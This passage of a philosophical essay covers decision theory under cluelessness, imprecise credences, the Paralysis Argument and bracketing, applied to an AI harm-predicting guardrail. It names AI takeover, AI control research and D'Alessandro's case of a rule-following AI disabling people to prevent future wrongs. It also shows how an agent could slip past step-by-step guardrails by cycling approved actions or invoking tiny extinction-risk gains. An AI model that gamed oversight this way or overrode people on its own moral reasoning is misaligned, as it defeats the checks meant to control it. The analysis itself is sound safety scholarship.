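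A stricter rule, which Mogensen calls the liberal rule, permits only options that come out best on at least one function in the set, so it would forbid the general drug. Another rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Under that rule, the general drug is the right choice. The rule also gives the right result for Elga's bets if the person thinks ahead, because taking both guarantees $5. Mogensen rejects it as a requirement of rationality because it would require everyone to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were true. He claims only that nobody has ruled out maximality, not that it is correct.

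### Two charities

Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges special experiences for seriously ill children, which cost about $7,500 each on average. The Against Malaria Foundation buys bednets for about $4.50 each, and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that this saves a young child's life for about $4,500. It seems obvious that someone who cares only about doing the most good should prefer the nets.

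But the clash of reasons that Greaves calls complex cluelessness applies here too. Studies disagree on whether preventing child deaths increases the population, because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. A larger population might produce more inventions or put more strain on the environment, and either could change the probability of human extinction. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing this probability by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. That implies at least 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, so a change of 10⁻¹⁶ in the probability of extinction would matter at least as much as the life of the child whom the nets save.

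No study can measure a change that small. Mogensen concludes that a reasonable set will contain at least one probability function on which the nets, compared with granting the wish, raise the risk by more than that. On that function the wish has the higher expected value, so maximality does not require a perfectly impartial donor to prefer the nets. It does not require the donor to prefer the wish either.

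The argument relies on the set being wide enough. Mogensen admits that he can't prove it is, and appeals instead to a strong intuition that the evidence is too poor to exclude the unfavourable function. The argument also relies on comparing only two options. If the nets do worse than the wish on some function because they lead to overpopulation, a family planning charity probably does better than either on that function. Under the liberal rule, alternatives of this kind could rule out the wish. Mogensen replies that many sensible-looking programmes turn out to have no effect or to backfire, so it is unclear whether a suitable alternative exists.

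The bluntest reply is that saving a child is obviously better than granting a wish, so one of the argument's premises must be false. Mogensen himself is inclined to believe this, but says he doesn't know how to state a decision theory that gives this result and still takes the uncertainty seriously. DiGiovanni answers in a 2026 summary that nobody can simply perceive which of two actions has the better total consequences, and that a judgement about the total is only as good as the judgements about its parts. That seems right about total consequences, and it is compatible with most of the common-sense verdict, because people have other reasons to save a child. DiGiovanni agrees that values such as compassion and honesty still apply when the total is unknown.

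### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

The arguments so far concern cases where the possible outcomes are known. Under unawareness, people haven't thought of some outcomes and know others only in very coarse terms. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that unawareness leaves it undetermined whether an action's long-run effect is positive or negative.

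His method starts with a list of describable futures, plus a "catch-all" for the rest. Descriptions such as "an AI with the wrong goals takes over" cover outcomes of very different value, so he splits each one into more specific versions and assigns each version a value. Because nothing determines exactly how likely each version is, he uses a set of probability distributions over them. He then applies the maximality rule again, so one action is better than another only if it has higher expected value under every distribution.

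DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, research on keeping AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are bad. The research might prevent an AI takeover, but it might also make companies complacent. He assumes it could change the probability that AIs permanently impose their own values by anything from −0.02 to +0.01, and the probability that benevolent humans settle the future by anything from −0.005 to +0.01. If a future settled by benevolent humans had a value of 1 and all other futures had a value of 0, the research would change expected value by anything from −0.005 to +0.01, so whether its effect is positive or negative depends on which distribution one uses.

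DiGiovanni says that he made up these ranges, and his point is that he has no grounds for narrower ones. Still, this means his conclusion depends entirely on how wide the ranges are. Someone with a decent argument that the second range starts at +0.001 would get a positive answer on the same simple valuation. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill took roughly this position on AI risk, arguing that no reasonable set includes a function on which work to reduce it saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underrate the ways such work can backfire.

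The unlisted outcomes might cancel, as the mirror-image dictators do. DiGiovanni objects that discovering a new consideration would change one's view of the rest and so break the symmetry. On its own, this objection is weak, because a credence of 0.5 in heads is reasonable before a toss even though everyone knows that looking at the coin will change it.

His point about sampling is better. The possibilities that occur to people aren't a random sample, because they depend on what people find interesting, whom they talk to and what they hope is true. If a company that sells agents lists the effects of a deletion, the effects it leaves out are probably harmful on balance. When several such biases work in different directions, it is hard to say whether the omitted possibilities are good or bad overall, and assuming that they cancel out exactly isn't an obvious default.

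DiGiovanni accepts intuitive estimates for ordinary decisions when people understand the mechanisms involved and have a record of success in similar cases. An experienced auditor meets both conditions when predicting the results of next year's audit, but nobody meets either when predicting the state of the world in 2300.

### Acting on a best guess

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, hosted a week-long debate on DiGiovanni's argument. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) count 76 essays. The judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld a special prize worth up to $50,000.

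One defence of best guesses, which DiGiovanni's summary credits to Richard Ngo, is that people face unawareness even in simple decisions and manage anyway. DiGiovanni replies that estimates stop being usable once the verdict depends on arbitrary ways of filling in the details. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, doubts that anyone can say where that point lies. An auditor's forecasts don't turn from informed to worthless in any particular year, but there can still be clear cases of each, and forecasts about the 2300s look clearly worthless.

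There is also mathematics for outcomes that nobody can name. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies a person who can't describe the next new thing but can bet on whether something new will turn up. After T observations that included k different kinds of thing, one family of rules gives the probability that the next observation is of a new kind as

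(αk + θ) / (T + θ),

where θ raises the initial expectation of novelty and α controls how far past surprises raise the expectation of more. Suppose a company has logged 200 server incidents of 12 kinds. With α = 0.2 and θ = 1, the probability that the next incident is of a new kind is 3.4/201, or about 0.017. With α = 0 it is about 0.005.

So we can sometimes estimate the probability that something we haven't thought of will happen. However, the formula needs a series of similar observations, and it gives the chance of a surprise but not the chance that the surprise will do harm. With only three observations, all of different kinds, the same two settings put the chance of a surprise at 0.4 and 0.25, and the choice of settings matters much more than the data.

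*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West 2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. A person may know all the relevant facts without having worked out what they imply. On this model, one can estimate how much is missing and keep deliberating until the risk is small enough. Chess programs do something similar when they decide how long to search, but they can learn from millions of finished games, and there is no comparable record of outcomes for the next three centuries.

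The best defence, I think most readers of this exchange would find, grants the imprecision and asks what follows.

If a person picks one probability function from the set and always chooses the option that is uniquely best on it, no alternative can be better on every function, because every alternative is worse on the one the person picked. Maximality therefore always permits acting on a best guess, as long as the guess is in the set. A person who keeps using the same function also will not refuse both of Elga's bets.

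Elliott Thornley's first-prize essay discusses third options and mixed actions, in which a person lets chance decide between options. In the doctor's case, tossing a fair coin to choose between the two specific drugs saves five patients in expectation, whatever the probability that the disease is viral. The general drug saves four, so the coin toss is better on every probability function in the set, and maximality forbids the general drug once the toss counts as an option. This shows that maximality can still rule out some choices when probabilities are severely imprecise. The guidance is odd, though, because after the toss the doctor holds a drug that maximality doesn't rank above the general one.

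The best guess may still be inaccurate. An action that is best on one probability function may be terrible on another, and the person who picked the first has no evidence against the second. A guardrail always has to choose, but having to choose doesn't provide that evidence.

Maximality is sensitive to the edges of the set, because a single extreme probability function can turn a clear verdict into no verdict. *A Note Against the Maximality Rule* (2026) objects that if people don't know where their set ends, they might as well give up on modelling the belief with probabilities. Magnus Vinding's essay, which shared second prize, proposes degrees of justification in place of a yes-or-no test.

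### One deletion under three rules

Suppose the harmful event is a major fraud or data theft at the company within thirty years. On some theories, deleting the logs encourages a habit that hides fraud, and the excess harm is as high as +0.03. On others, the habit mostly leaves thieves less data to steal, and the excess harm is as low as −0.02. The threshold is 0.01. All these numbers are invented.

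A rule that uses the highest estimate blocks the deletion, because 0.03 is above the threshold of 0.01. Bengio and colleagues describe this cautious way of using a committee of theories. However, the rule may block a deletion that would have prevented harm in two cases out of a hundred. It also works only if it is never applied to abstention. Compared with deleting the files, leaving them alone has an excess harm between −0.03 and +0.02, so the same rule would block that too.

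Averaging with equal weight across the range gives 0.005, so the deletion runs. But the average hides the disagreement. If 0.03 is the right figure, a thousand such deletions lead to 30 additional harms rather than the five implied by the average. The weights also need a justification. If all the weight is on the two extremes, the deletion no longer runs once the higher one gets more than 60%.

To apply maximality, we can treat the threshold as the amount of excess harm that the action's benefits would offset. Deleting is then better on the estimates below 0.01 and worse on those above it, so maximality permits both options and the guardrail needs a default. If the default is to abstain, the deletion runs only when every estimate is below the threshold, which is the same as the highest-estimate rule. If the default is to act, the guardrail blocks the deletion only when every estimate is above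 the threshold, so a single optimistic theory is enough to allow it.

Elga's problem returns when there are two actions. Suppose the agent also proposes a permanent archive of other company records. An archive helps both investigators and thieves, so it does harm under exactly those theories where deletion does good. Let the archive's excess harm be −x − 0.005 under any theory where the deletion's is x, and suppose the two effects add.

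| Proposal | Excess harm | Highest estimate | Average | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the logs | −0.02 to +0.03 | block | run | either |
| Build the archive | −0.035 to +0.015 | block | run | either |
| Do both | −0.005 | run | run | run |

Taking both actions reduces the probability of harm on every theory in the set. The highest-estimate rule still blocks each action when it comes up alone, and maximality allows a guardrail to block it too. To avoid this, the scaffold would have to submit the two actions as a single plan.

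## Arguments that a rule against causing harm would forbid almost everything

A rule that blocks an action based on the highest estimate of its harm is usable only if people don't apply it to inaction too. Common-sense morality similarly judges acting more strictly than not acting. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to get organs for five dying ones. A surgeon who refuses lets five people die, but most people find letting someone die easier to justify than killing. Philosophers call a rule against killing even to save more people a constraint on doing harm, and they call theories that include such constraints deontological.

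A guardrail based only on the harm an action would cause works like a constraint. It ignores harm the action would prevent and treats doing nothing as safe. Several philosophers argue that a constraint against causing harm, taken seriously, forbids almost everything, because the effects of almost any act continue indefinitely and some of them are deadly.

### A drive to the supermarket

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, apply this to someone who drives to the supermarket to buy milk. Their argument, which a journal published in 2021, goes as follows:

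1. The drive slightly delays other people, and so may change which children they conceive.
2. Those children and their descendants will cause some deaths and prevent others, in numbers that grow over time.
3. The driver has no more reason to expect distant deaths from going out than from staying at home.
4. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm.
5. Reasons against doing harm are also stronger than reasons for doing an equal amount of good.
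6. Doing good is not much better than letting the same good happen.
7. People who sit still at home merely allow whatever follows.
8. So the distant effects count heavily against going out, and they far outweigh the milk. People should do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd and offer the argument as a reason to doubt the constraints.

They estimate that an act which affects 700,000 days of people's lives has probably changed a conception, if each person has one child on average. That seems very cautious, because a life of 77 years lasts about 28,000 days, so 700,000 days should include about 25 conceptions. One drive directly affects far fewer days and may change no conceptions, but a small change to someone's day can also alter the days after it, and the argument needs only a risk of changing a conception.

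The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three in every thousand accidents are fatal, so each motorist has roughly a 1% chance of being in a fatal accident. Once a drive has led to the births of 500 motorists who would not otherwise have lived, the chance that at least one of them is in a fatal accident is about 99%.

The distinction between doing and allowing can't support the argument by itself. It doesn't explain why it is wrong to drive over one person on a narrow path to reach five who are drowning, because the driver also actively saves the five. There must be a further asymmetry between harming and benefiting. MacAskill and Mogensen also argue that a defender of constraints can't rely on extra credit for doing good to offset the extra blame for doing harm. In their example, there is only one vial of a drug, and you can either give it to one patient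 or let somebody else use it to save five patients you can't reach. Obviously you should let the other person have it, so saving people yourself can't be worth much more than letting someone else save them.

They also compare the drive to shaking a sealed box of magic dice. There are two dice in the box. A roll below the average saves a life, any other roll kills someone, and you earn a dollar for shaking the box. On standard deontological views, you shouldn't shake it. The example is slightly unfair, because an exactly average roll also kills. With ordinary six-sided dice, 21 of the 36 possible rolls are deadly, so a consequentialist would refuse too. Replacing the dice with a fair coin fixes this, and a deontologist would still refuse.

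### Why the good and bad effects stop cancelling

Suppose the drive leads to 1,000 distant deaths that staying at home would have avoided, and prevents 1,000 others that staying at home would have led to. When we calculate expected value, these deaths cancel, as the two dictators did, and only the value of getting the milk remains.

If a death that someone causes counts three times as much as a death that someone allows or prevents, the drive scores −3,000 for the deaths it causes and +1,000 for the deaths it prevents, a total of −2,000. Staying at home scores −1,000 for the deaths it allows and +1,000 for the lives it allows to continue, a total of zero. To justify the trip, the driver would have to be on the way to save 2,000 people.

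A guardrail that counts only harms goes further, because it gives no weight to the lives saved. If the harm query is "Will this action ever lead to a death?", the probability is close to 1 for the drive, for deleting log files and for releasing an engineered virus. Any ordinary threshold blocks all three, and the estimate no longer helps to tell them apart.

Subtracting the probability of harm under abstention can fix this, but the result depends on how the event is worded. The probability that "a fatal road accident happens in the next thousand years" is close to 1 whether or not the agent acts, so the excess harm is about zero. The probability that "the agent's action causes a fatal road accident" is close to 1 if the agent acts and exactly 0 if it abstains, because an agent that abstains has taken no action. The excess harm is then close to 1, and the guardrail blocks everything again.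 The subtraction works only if accidents that follow from abstention also count.

Doing nothing has just as many physical consequences as acting. If an AI doesn't clear a disk, the administrator who stays late to do it delays a different set of strangers. The Paralysis Argument therefore depends on the moral claim that people who do nothing merely allow what follows.

### Whether doing nothing is harmless

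You can kill someone by staying still, for example if an earthquake throws you on top of them and they can't breathe under your weight. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a general test, on which you make something happen if explaining it requires a fact about your behaviour that rules out most of the ways you could have moved. Sitting still rules out nearly all of them, so on this test a person who sits motionless at home makes the resulting future happen just as much as a person who drives.

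MacAskill and Mogensen answer that this may be true of the future as a whole without being true of each event in it. If one option leads to three events and every other option leads to two of them, only the first produces all three, but each event would have happened under most of the alternatives. The logic is sound, but it fits badly with their first premise. If almost any act changes who is born, then a person born generations from now because you sat still would probably not exist if you had done almost anything else.

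MacAskill and Mogensen also reply that Bennett's test gives the wrong result in some cases. Suppose Henry lies daydreaming in a sealed room, and unless he moves, settling dust will close an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Most people would say that Henry lets Bill die if he stays still, but Bennett's test implies that he kills Bill. MacAskill and Mogensen say they aren't fully confident that their argument requires people to stay still. If it doesn't, they expect it to require something almost as bad, such as giving in to every impulse and never making a plan.

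The designers of a guardrail don't have to settle this, because they can define the baseline to include whatever follows from abstention. But then they can no longer assume that abstention is safe. The predictor has to estimate what will happen if nobody clears the disk, and the guardrail needs a way to choose when both acting and abstaining look harmful.

### Thresholds and exceptions

An absolute constraint against killing innocent people applies no matter how many others a killing would save. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith examine how such a rule applies when nobody is sure whether an act would break it. The rule forbids nearly everything if it covers every act that has some chance of killing an innocent person, and almost nothing if it covers only acts that are certain to do so. The obvious compromise is to forbid acts whose probability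 of killing an innocent person exceeds some threshold.

In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Shooting is a legitimate defence if the skier means to kill them, but the skier may not know that anyone is below. Suppose the rule permits shooting when the chance that the skier is innocent is under 5%, and here it is 4%. Now add a second skier above another ten people, with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits shooting either one. But the chance of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so the rule seems to permit each shot but forbid taking both. A guardrail that checks one step at a time has the same problem, as in the 25-step game.

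Most defenders of constraints do not treat them as absolute and would allow killing one person to save billions. Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, argues that this flexibility doesn't stop a constraint against causing harm from forbidding almost everything. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested that a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil might set off a tornado in Texas. A hermit who only tends a garden runs a far greater risk of such effects than a butterfly does, and runs it millions of times over a lifetime. Some of the hermit's movements will almost certainly lead to deadly disasters, and others will prevent them.

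Allowing exceptions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a rule permits killing only if it saves at least five times as many people. Someone who gives most of a high income to charity might knowingly save 1,000 people over a career. If that person's movements also lead to 10,000 unforeseeable deaths and prevent 10,000 others, they save 11,000 people and kill 10,000, a ratio of only 1.1. The more distant effects there are, the closer the ratio gets to 1, so a rule that demands any fixed ratio above 1 eventually forbids even the most generous life. Nye notes that forbidding only actions with a high enough probability of causing a death doesn't help either, because staying alive almost certainly leads to a death somewhere. Under such a rule, people would have to let themselves die. Nye concludes that there are no constraints of this kind.

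MacAskill and Mogensen consider chaos theory a distraction, because chaotic systems can be quite stable on a large scale even when their details are unpredictable. Their argument relies instead on the timing of conceptions.

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects that the good and bad effects may not be evenly matched. Many people live long lives with little pain, so an act that changes who exists might cause far more benefit than harm, perhaps enough to meet a demanding ratio of benefit to harm. This could justify the harms that new people experience in their own lives. It less clearly justifies the deaths they cause, because most people who believe in constraints think one person's happy life doesn't compensate somebody else for being run over.

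### Leaving some harms out

Other replies keep the constraint but apply it to fewer harms. Lenman holds that a conscientious person may ordinarily ignore effects that nobody could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that no workable definition of "foreseeable" gives this result. If an effect counts only when you can know that it will happen, reckless driving becomes acceptable. If it counts only above some fixed probability, you may press a button whose chance of killing people is just below the cut-off, whether it would kill one person or a million. The cut-off therefore has to fall as the harm grows, but a rule that works this way weighs harms by their probability, as the Paralysis Argument already does.

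Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, adds that distant harms are foreseeable as a group. Suppose you could pour an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will one day turn poisonous. You can't predict who will drink the water or when, but the constraint against causing harm still gives you a reason not to pour it in.

A guardrail that ignored improbable harms would have two problems, which Barrington (2022) describes in *Deontological decision theory*. People who ignore every possibility below a cut-off can't distinguish a small risk from a much smaller one if both fall below it, and their choices depend on how they divide up the possibilities. For example, a guardrail with a cut-off of 0.01 would count a 0.012 probability that deleting the logs hides a crime. If its designers listed fraud, theft and bribery separately, at 0.004 each, it would ignore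 all three.

Most of the deaths in the supermarket case result from other people's later choices, and some philosophers think that someone else's free choice breaks the causal chain between an act and a later harm. MacAskill and Mogensen's counterexample is an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator. The dictator would do the killing, but the trader should still refuse, even if a competitor would make the sale. A guardrail that excluded harms caused through other people's free choices would miss much of what people want it to stop, which is help for users who intend to do harm themselves. A predictor that ignored everything after the user's free choice would forecast no harm from giving someone instructions for a bomb.

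A long and complicated causal chain doesn't excuse causing harm either. Suppose a conjuror tells you that pressing a button will start a machine with millions of unknown parts, and that the person in the middle of the front row will end up dead. If you press it, you kill that person. Nye makes a similar point about unknown victims. A dictator is about to shoot five people, and you can prevent this either by shooting one innocent person yourself or by pressing a button that sends robots to kill four people chosen from a database of everyone in the world. It would be ridiculous to kill the four rather than the one on the grounds that you don't know who the four will be.

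Some philosophers hold that an act harms people only if they would have been better off without it. On that view, the drive doesn't harm those who owe their existence to it, provided their lives are worth living. But it can still harm people who would have existed anyway, such as someone killed in an accident with a driver who owes their existence to the drive. MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone the drive affects owes their existence to it.

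Chappell offers a narrower constraint in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), crediting the idea to David O'Brien. The constraint would cover only harms that a person intends or uses as a means. The driver doesn't intend the distant accidents, so it wouldn't apply to them. The accidents would still count against the drive, but equal benefits could offset them.

Nye had already argued against this limit with a case in which five people are dying of organ failure. You can save them by taking the organs of one healthy person, or by driving over four people trapped on the road to fetch a medicine. The limit favours killing the four over killing the one, because the four deaths are only a side effect. Chappell acknowledges Nye's arguments and suspects that intuitions about constraints mostly reflect how vivid the victim is. An intention test would also make a poor guardrail. An agent that deletes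 the only record of a fraud to free disk space intends no harm, and preventing such accidents is a large part of a guardrail's purpose.

### The risk to each person

Unruh thinks people are permitted to impose small risks on others, as they do when they cook with gas, because a ban on every risky act would take away their control over their own lives. But this doesn't answer the Paralysis Argument, because the probability that a car trip eventually leads to a death somewhere is close to 1.

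Her solution is to look at the risk to each possible victim. Ann endangers drivers if she puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it is likely to fall onto the road. In another version, a rock is already on the rail, and Ann swaps it for an identical one that is just as likely to fall, but probably at a different moment. If the new rock kills someone, that person might have lived had she left the old one, but the swap did not raise any driver's risk beforehand. Unruh argues that everyday acts are like the swap. For any given person who will be alive in 200 years, a drive today is as likely to prevent their early death as to cause it, so the reason against doing harm is too weak to forbid the drive.

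The essay on the EA Forum gives a similar example. You cut off another car in traffic, unaware that its driver is on the way to rob a bank. This delays the robbery by a few minutes and changes how it unfolds, but you have not harmed the people in the bank.

MacAskill and Mogensen object to this kind of reply with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance with an AI that prevents it from braking for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths among the patients on board than it would prevent. Everyone in the town has a better chance of survival with the ambulance than without it, but MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would still be wrong.

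Excess harm already compares risks with and without an action, so a guardrail can adopt Unruh's reply quite easily. In the ambulance case, the definition of H then determines whether the guardrail enforces a constraint or just counts deaths. Suppose the ambulance cuts each resident's yearly risk of dying from a medical emergency from 0.0010 to 0.0004, but adds a 0.0001 risk of being fatally run over by it. If H is a resident's death from either cause, the excess harm per resident is −0.0005 and the guardrail allows the purchase. If H is only a resident's death from being run over by the ambulance, the excess harm is +0.0001 and a strict enough threshold blocks the purchase.

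The arms trader example shows another drawback. If a competitor would sell the dictator the same weapons, the sale raises nobody's risk, so the excess harm is zero and the guardrail allows it. The same can be true of an AI model asked for dangerous instructions that another model would provide. Designers who want a refusal in such cases need an absolute limit as well as the comparison. The reply also assumes that an action is as likely to prevent harm as to cause it. That assumption is reasonable for the births that follow from deleting log files, but not for a growing habit of letting agents discard records.

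MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution, which is to act to improve the very long-run future, so that the expected good is large enough to justify the harm. They accept that this is extremely demanding. The EA Forum essay objects that it wouldn't work, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes a long and terrible one more likely, and a strong constraint would forbid taking that risk. A guardrail that counted such benefits would also be easy to exploit, since an agent could justify almost any foreseeable harm by claiming to make extinction very slightly less likely.

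### AI systems that follow rules against harm

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that following the rules deontologists defend could make a powerful AI more dangerous, even though those rules look promising because they tell an agent not to harm people.

A ban on any action with a nonzero probability of serious harm would leave the AI unable to act. Banning only actions whose probability of serious harm exceeds a threshold solves that problem, but it gives the AI no basis for choosing between two forbidden actions. If the AI had to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, it would need a further rule that counts extinction as worse.

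An AI that accepted the Paralysis Argument might not simply switch itself off. D'Alessandro points out that people would probably replace an AI that ignored many of their requests, and that an AI might interpret its duty differently. Many deontologists think that people should make sure they avoid future wrongdoing. An AI with this view might expect people to use it to create huge numbers of new beings, for example by helping to settle other galaxies. If it believed that creating beings who will suffer is a serious wrong, it would have a reason to stop those people first. D'Alessandro compares about 10¹⁰ living people with 10²³ or even 10³⁸ future beings. An AI that aimed only to minimise its own total wrongdoing might kill or disable living people to avoid creating the future beings, while one that refused to do any wrong along the way might instead persuade people to stop having children.

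This danger comes from an AI that makes plans about its own future conduct. A predictor that only answers questions about harm, and really has no goals, would not try to prevent its own future wrongs. The agent it supervises might try to prevent its own, if developers had trained it on such rules. Companies will also replace a guardrail that blocks everything, as they would any other unhelpful system.

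D'Alessandro considers several remedies. Developers could add strict safety duties that override the other rules, but the two sets of rules may conflict. If persuading people not to have children were the only way to avoid doing harm, and a safety duty forbade it, it's unclear what the AI should do. Developers could also weaken the asymmetry, so that a harm counts only twice as much as an equal benefit. In the supermarket example, the drive would score −2,000 for the deaths and +1,000 for the lives saved, which is still worse than staying at home. The total reaches zero only if harms and benefits count equally, and the rule is then no longer a constraint. D'Alessandro notes that the closer harms and benefits come to equal weight, the more the theory looks like consequentialism.

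D'Alessandro thinks Unruh's 2023 answer to the Paralysis Argument is correct. On that answer, if an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. In the supermarket example, the thousand distant deaths therefore get a weight of one, while a death that the driver can foresee gets a weight of three. The distant effects then add up to zero, so the driver may go to the supermarket but must still brake for pedestrians.

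## Arguments for leaving unforeseeable effects out of the estimate

Unruh's answer deals with the births that follow from a delay at a ticket barrier, but not with a growing habit of discarding records. The designers of a guardrail could instead leave some effects out of the estimate. There are several ways to do this, and people often confuse them.

### A horizon, foreseeability and bracketing

A *fixed horizon* counts effects up to a set time, such as thirty days from now. *Foreseeability* counts whatever the evidence lets someone anticipate, however late it comes. *Bracketing* sets aside whatever one is clueless about and decides by the rest. For the log files, they give different answers:

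| Effect of deleting the logs | Thirty-day horizon | Foreseeability | Bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payroll database keeps running this week | counts | counts | counts |
| A stranger loses a few seconds at the ticket barrier tonight | counts | left out | makes no difference |
| Next year's audit fails to trace a fraud | left out | counts | counts |
| Staff get used to agents discarding records | left out | counts | set aside |
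| Different people are born over the next century | left out | left out | makes no difference |

The delay at the barrier falls within the horizon, but its unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation, so its excess harm is zero. A predictor that works from a posterior therefore more or less automatically counts only foreseeable effects. Adding a horizon or bracketing, however, can change its estimate.

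Foreseeability and bracketing treat the habit differently. An auditor can anticipate its effects on both fraud and theft, so under foreseeability both effects stay in the estimate and the predictor has to put a number on them. Under bracketing the predictor doesn't need that number, because both effects are set aside when nobody can tell which is larger.

### How bracketing works

If you know that a donation will save a child, it seems odd to ignore the child just because you can't tell what the donation will do to the world's population. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this intuition into two procedures. Both start from imprecise credences, represented by a set of probability functions, and a list of beneficiaries, which may be people, short episodes in people's lives, or regions of space and time. One option is better for a beneficiary or group if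 its expected value for them is at least as high on every probability function in the set and higher on at least one. If the expected value is higher for one option on some functions and higher for the other option on others, you are clueless about that beneficiary or group.

Bottom-up bracketing considers each beneficiary separately. It leaves out everyone about whom one is clueless, adds up the expected values for the rest, and compares the options by that total.

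Top-down bracketing uses every group about which one is not clueless, except those that are part of a larger group of that kind. An option ranks higher if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one.

Kollin and colleagues apply both bracketing procedures to Mogensen's two charities. The nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise die of malaria, and the wish is worth 1 to a sick child. Future people, treated as a single beneficiary, get −100 if the world's resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the money goes to the wish and somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8 if it goes to the nets. The total expected value is then 6 for the wish and anything from −60 to 15 for the nets, so maximality permits either. Both procedures are supposed to set future people aside and choose the nets, since 10 is more than 1.

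The numbers don't quite produce this result. If the range starts at 0.3, the nets are never better for future people than the wish, and on most functions they are worse. That isn't cluelessness by the paper's definition, so future people still count and neither procedure gives a verdict. The example works if the range starts at 0.2. Future people then get between −70 and 20 from the nets and 5 from the wish, so the nets are better for them on some functions and worse on others. Both procedures therefore leave future people out and favour the nets.

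Oddly, the repair lets bracketing give a clear verdict where it gave none before, even though widening the range means knowing less about how the nets affect the future. A donor who then learned that the nets can't reduce the risk of depletion would lose that guidance.

### An option that is worse whatever happens

The two procedures can give different results. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 for certain and gives 10 to either Bob or Carla. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of the two would get nothing under A. Nobody has any evidence about who that is, so the probability that A helps Bob ranges from 0 to 1.

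Bob does better under A if this probability is above 2/3 and better under B if it is below, and Carla is in the mirror-image position. Bottom-up bracketing leaves them both out and selects A because of Ann's 1. But the total is certain to be 11 under A and 20 under B. Choosing A therefore violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if its total is at least as high in every possible case and higher in at least one.

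Top-down bracketing chooses B because nobody is clueless about the combined effect on the three people. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason. A guardrail built on the bottom-up procedure could allow an action that was certain to do more harm in total, just because nobody knew which customer would suffer.

### Rankings that go in a circle

Both procedures can rank X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. Kollin and colleagues show this with two people and an unknown fact whose probability ranges from 0 to 1:

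| Option | First person | Second person, if the fact is true | Second person, if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Between X and Y, which option is better for the second person depends on the unknown fact, so both procedures leave that person out and X wins by 2 to 1. Y beats Z by 1 to 0 for the same reason. Between X and Z, the second person is better off with Z either way, by 8 or by 10, which outweighs the first person's loss of 2, so Z beats X. The circle arises because the second person is left out of the first two comparisons but counted in the third.

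If all three options are available, each ranks below another, so a rule of choosing the top one gives no answer. Kollin and colleagues suggest ruling out an option only if some alternative beats it and everything that option beats. This test doesn't rule out X, Y or Z.

The more serious worry is about a series of choices. Suppose you hold X and can swap it for X⁻, which is slightly worse for both people. If you decline, you can swap X for Y instead, and if you decline that too, for Z. At the last offer, you would swap X for Z. Knowing this, you would take Y at the second offer, because Y ranks above Z. Your first choice is therefore between X⁻ and Y, and you take X⁻ because it ranks higher, although you could have kept X by declining all three offers.

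Kollin and colleagues reply that a person should screen whole plans before bracketing. A plan fails if it ever requires choosing something with a clearly worse total than another workable plan offers, so no plan that gives up value for nothing can pass. Z has a higher total than X or X⁻ whether the unknown fact is true or false, so plans that end with X or X⁻ fail. The remaining plans end with Y or Z, and bracketing picks Y.

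The drawback is that you end up with Y even though a direct comparison ranks X⁻ above it. The paper accepts this because, it argues, clear totals should take priority over bracketing. It also concedes that the rule may fail to recommend gathering information when doing so is obviously sensible.

A guardrail that checks one action at a time can't use this reply. An agent could move a system from Y to X, from X to Z and from Z back to Y, getting approval for each step and wasting a little money on each cycle. The scaffold would have to submit the whole plan to the guardrail, as in Elga's case.

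### The choice of groups

The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to this kind of reasoning in general. He argues that if it is unclear which option is better for Bob, the reasons that concern Bob aren't evenly balanced, so there is no tie for Ann's interests to break. Kollin and colleagues answer that this assumes one model of how reasons combine. Their reply is fair, but the positive case for bracketing still rests mostly on how sensible its verdicts seem.

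Those verdicts depend on how one divides the effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting the logs causes suppliers 1 unit of harm this year because a fraud goes untraced, and spares customers 2 units of harm by removing data that thieves could steal. In later years, the habit of discarding records affects only customers, and its effect on them could range from 5 units of harm to 5 units of good.

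If we group the effects by time, we are clueless about the later years and set them aside. The deletion reduces this year's total harm by one unit, so it goes ahead. If we group the effects by who is affected, we are clueless about the customers, who could end up 3 units worse off or 7 better off. Setting them aside leaves only the suppliers' loss, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. Under both procedures, the same facts can lead to different decisions depending on how we group the effects.

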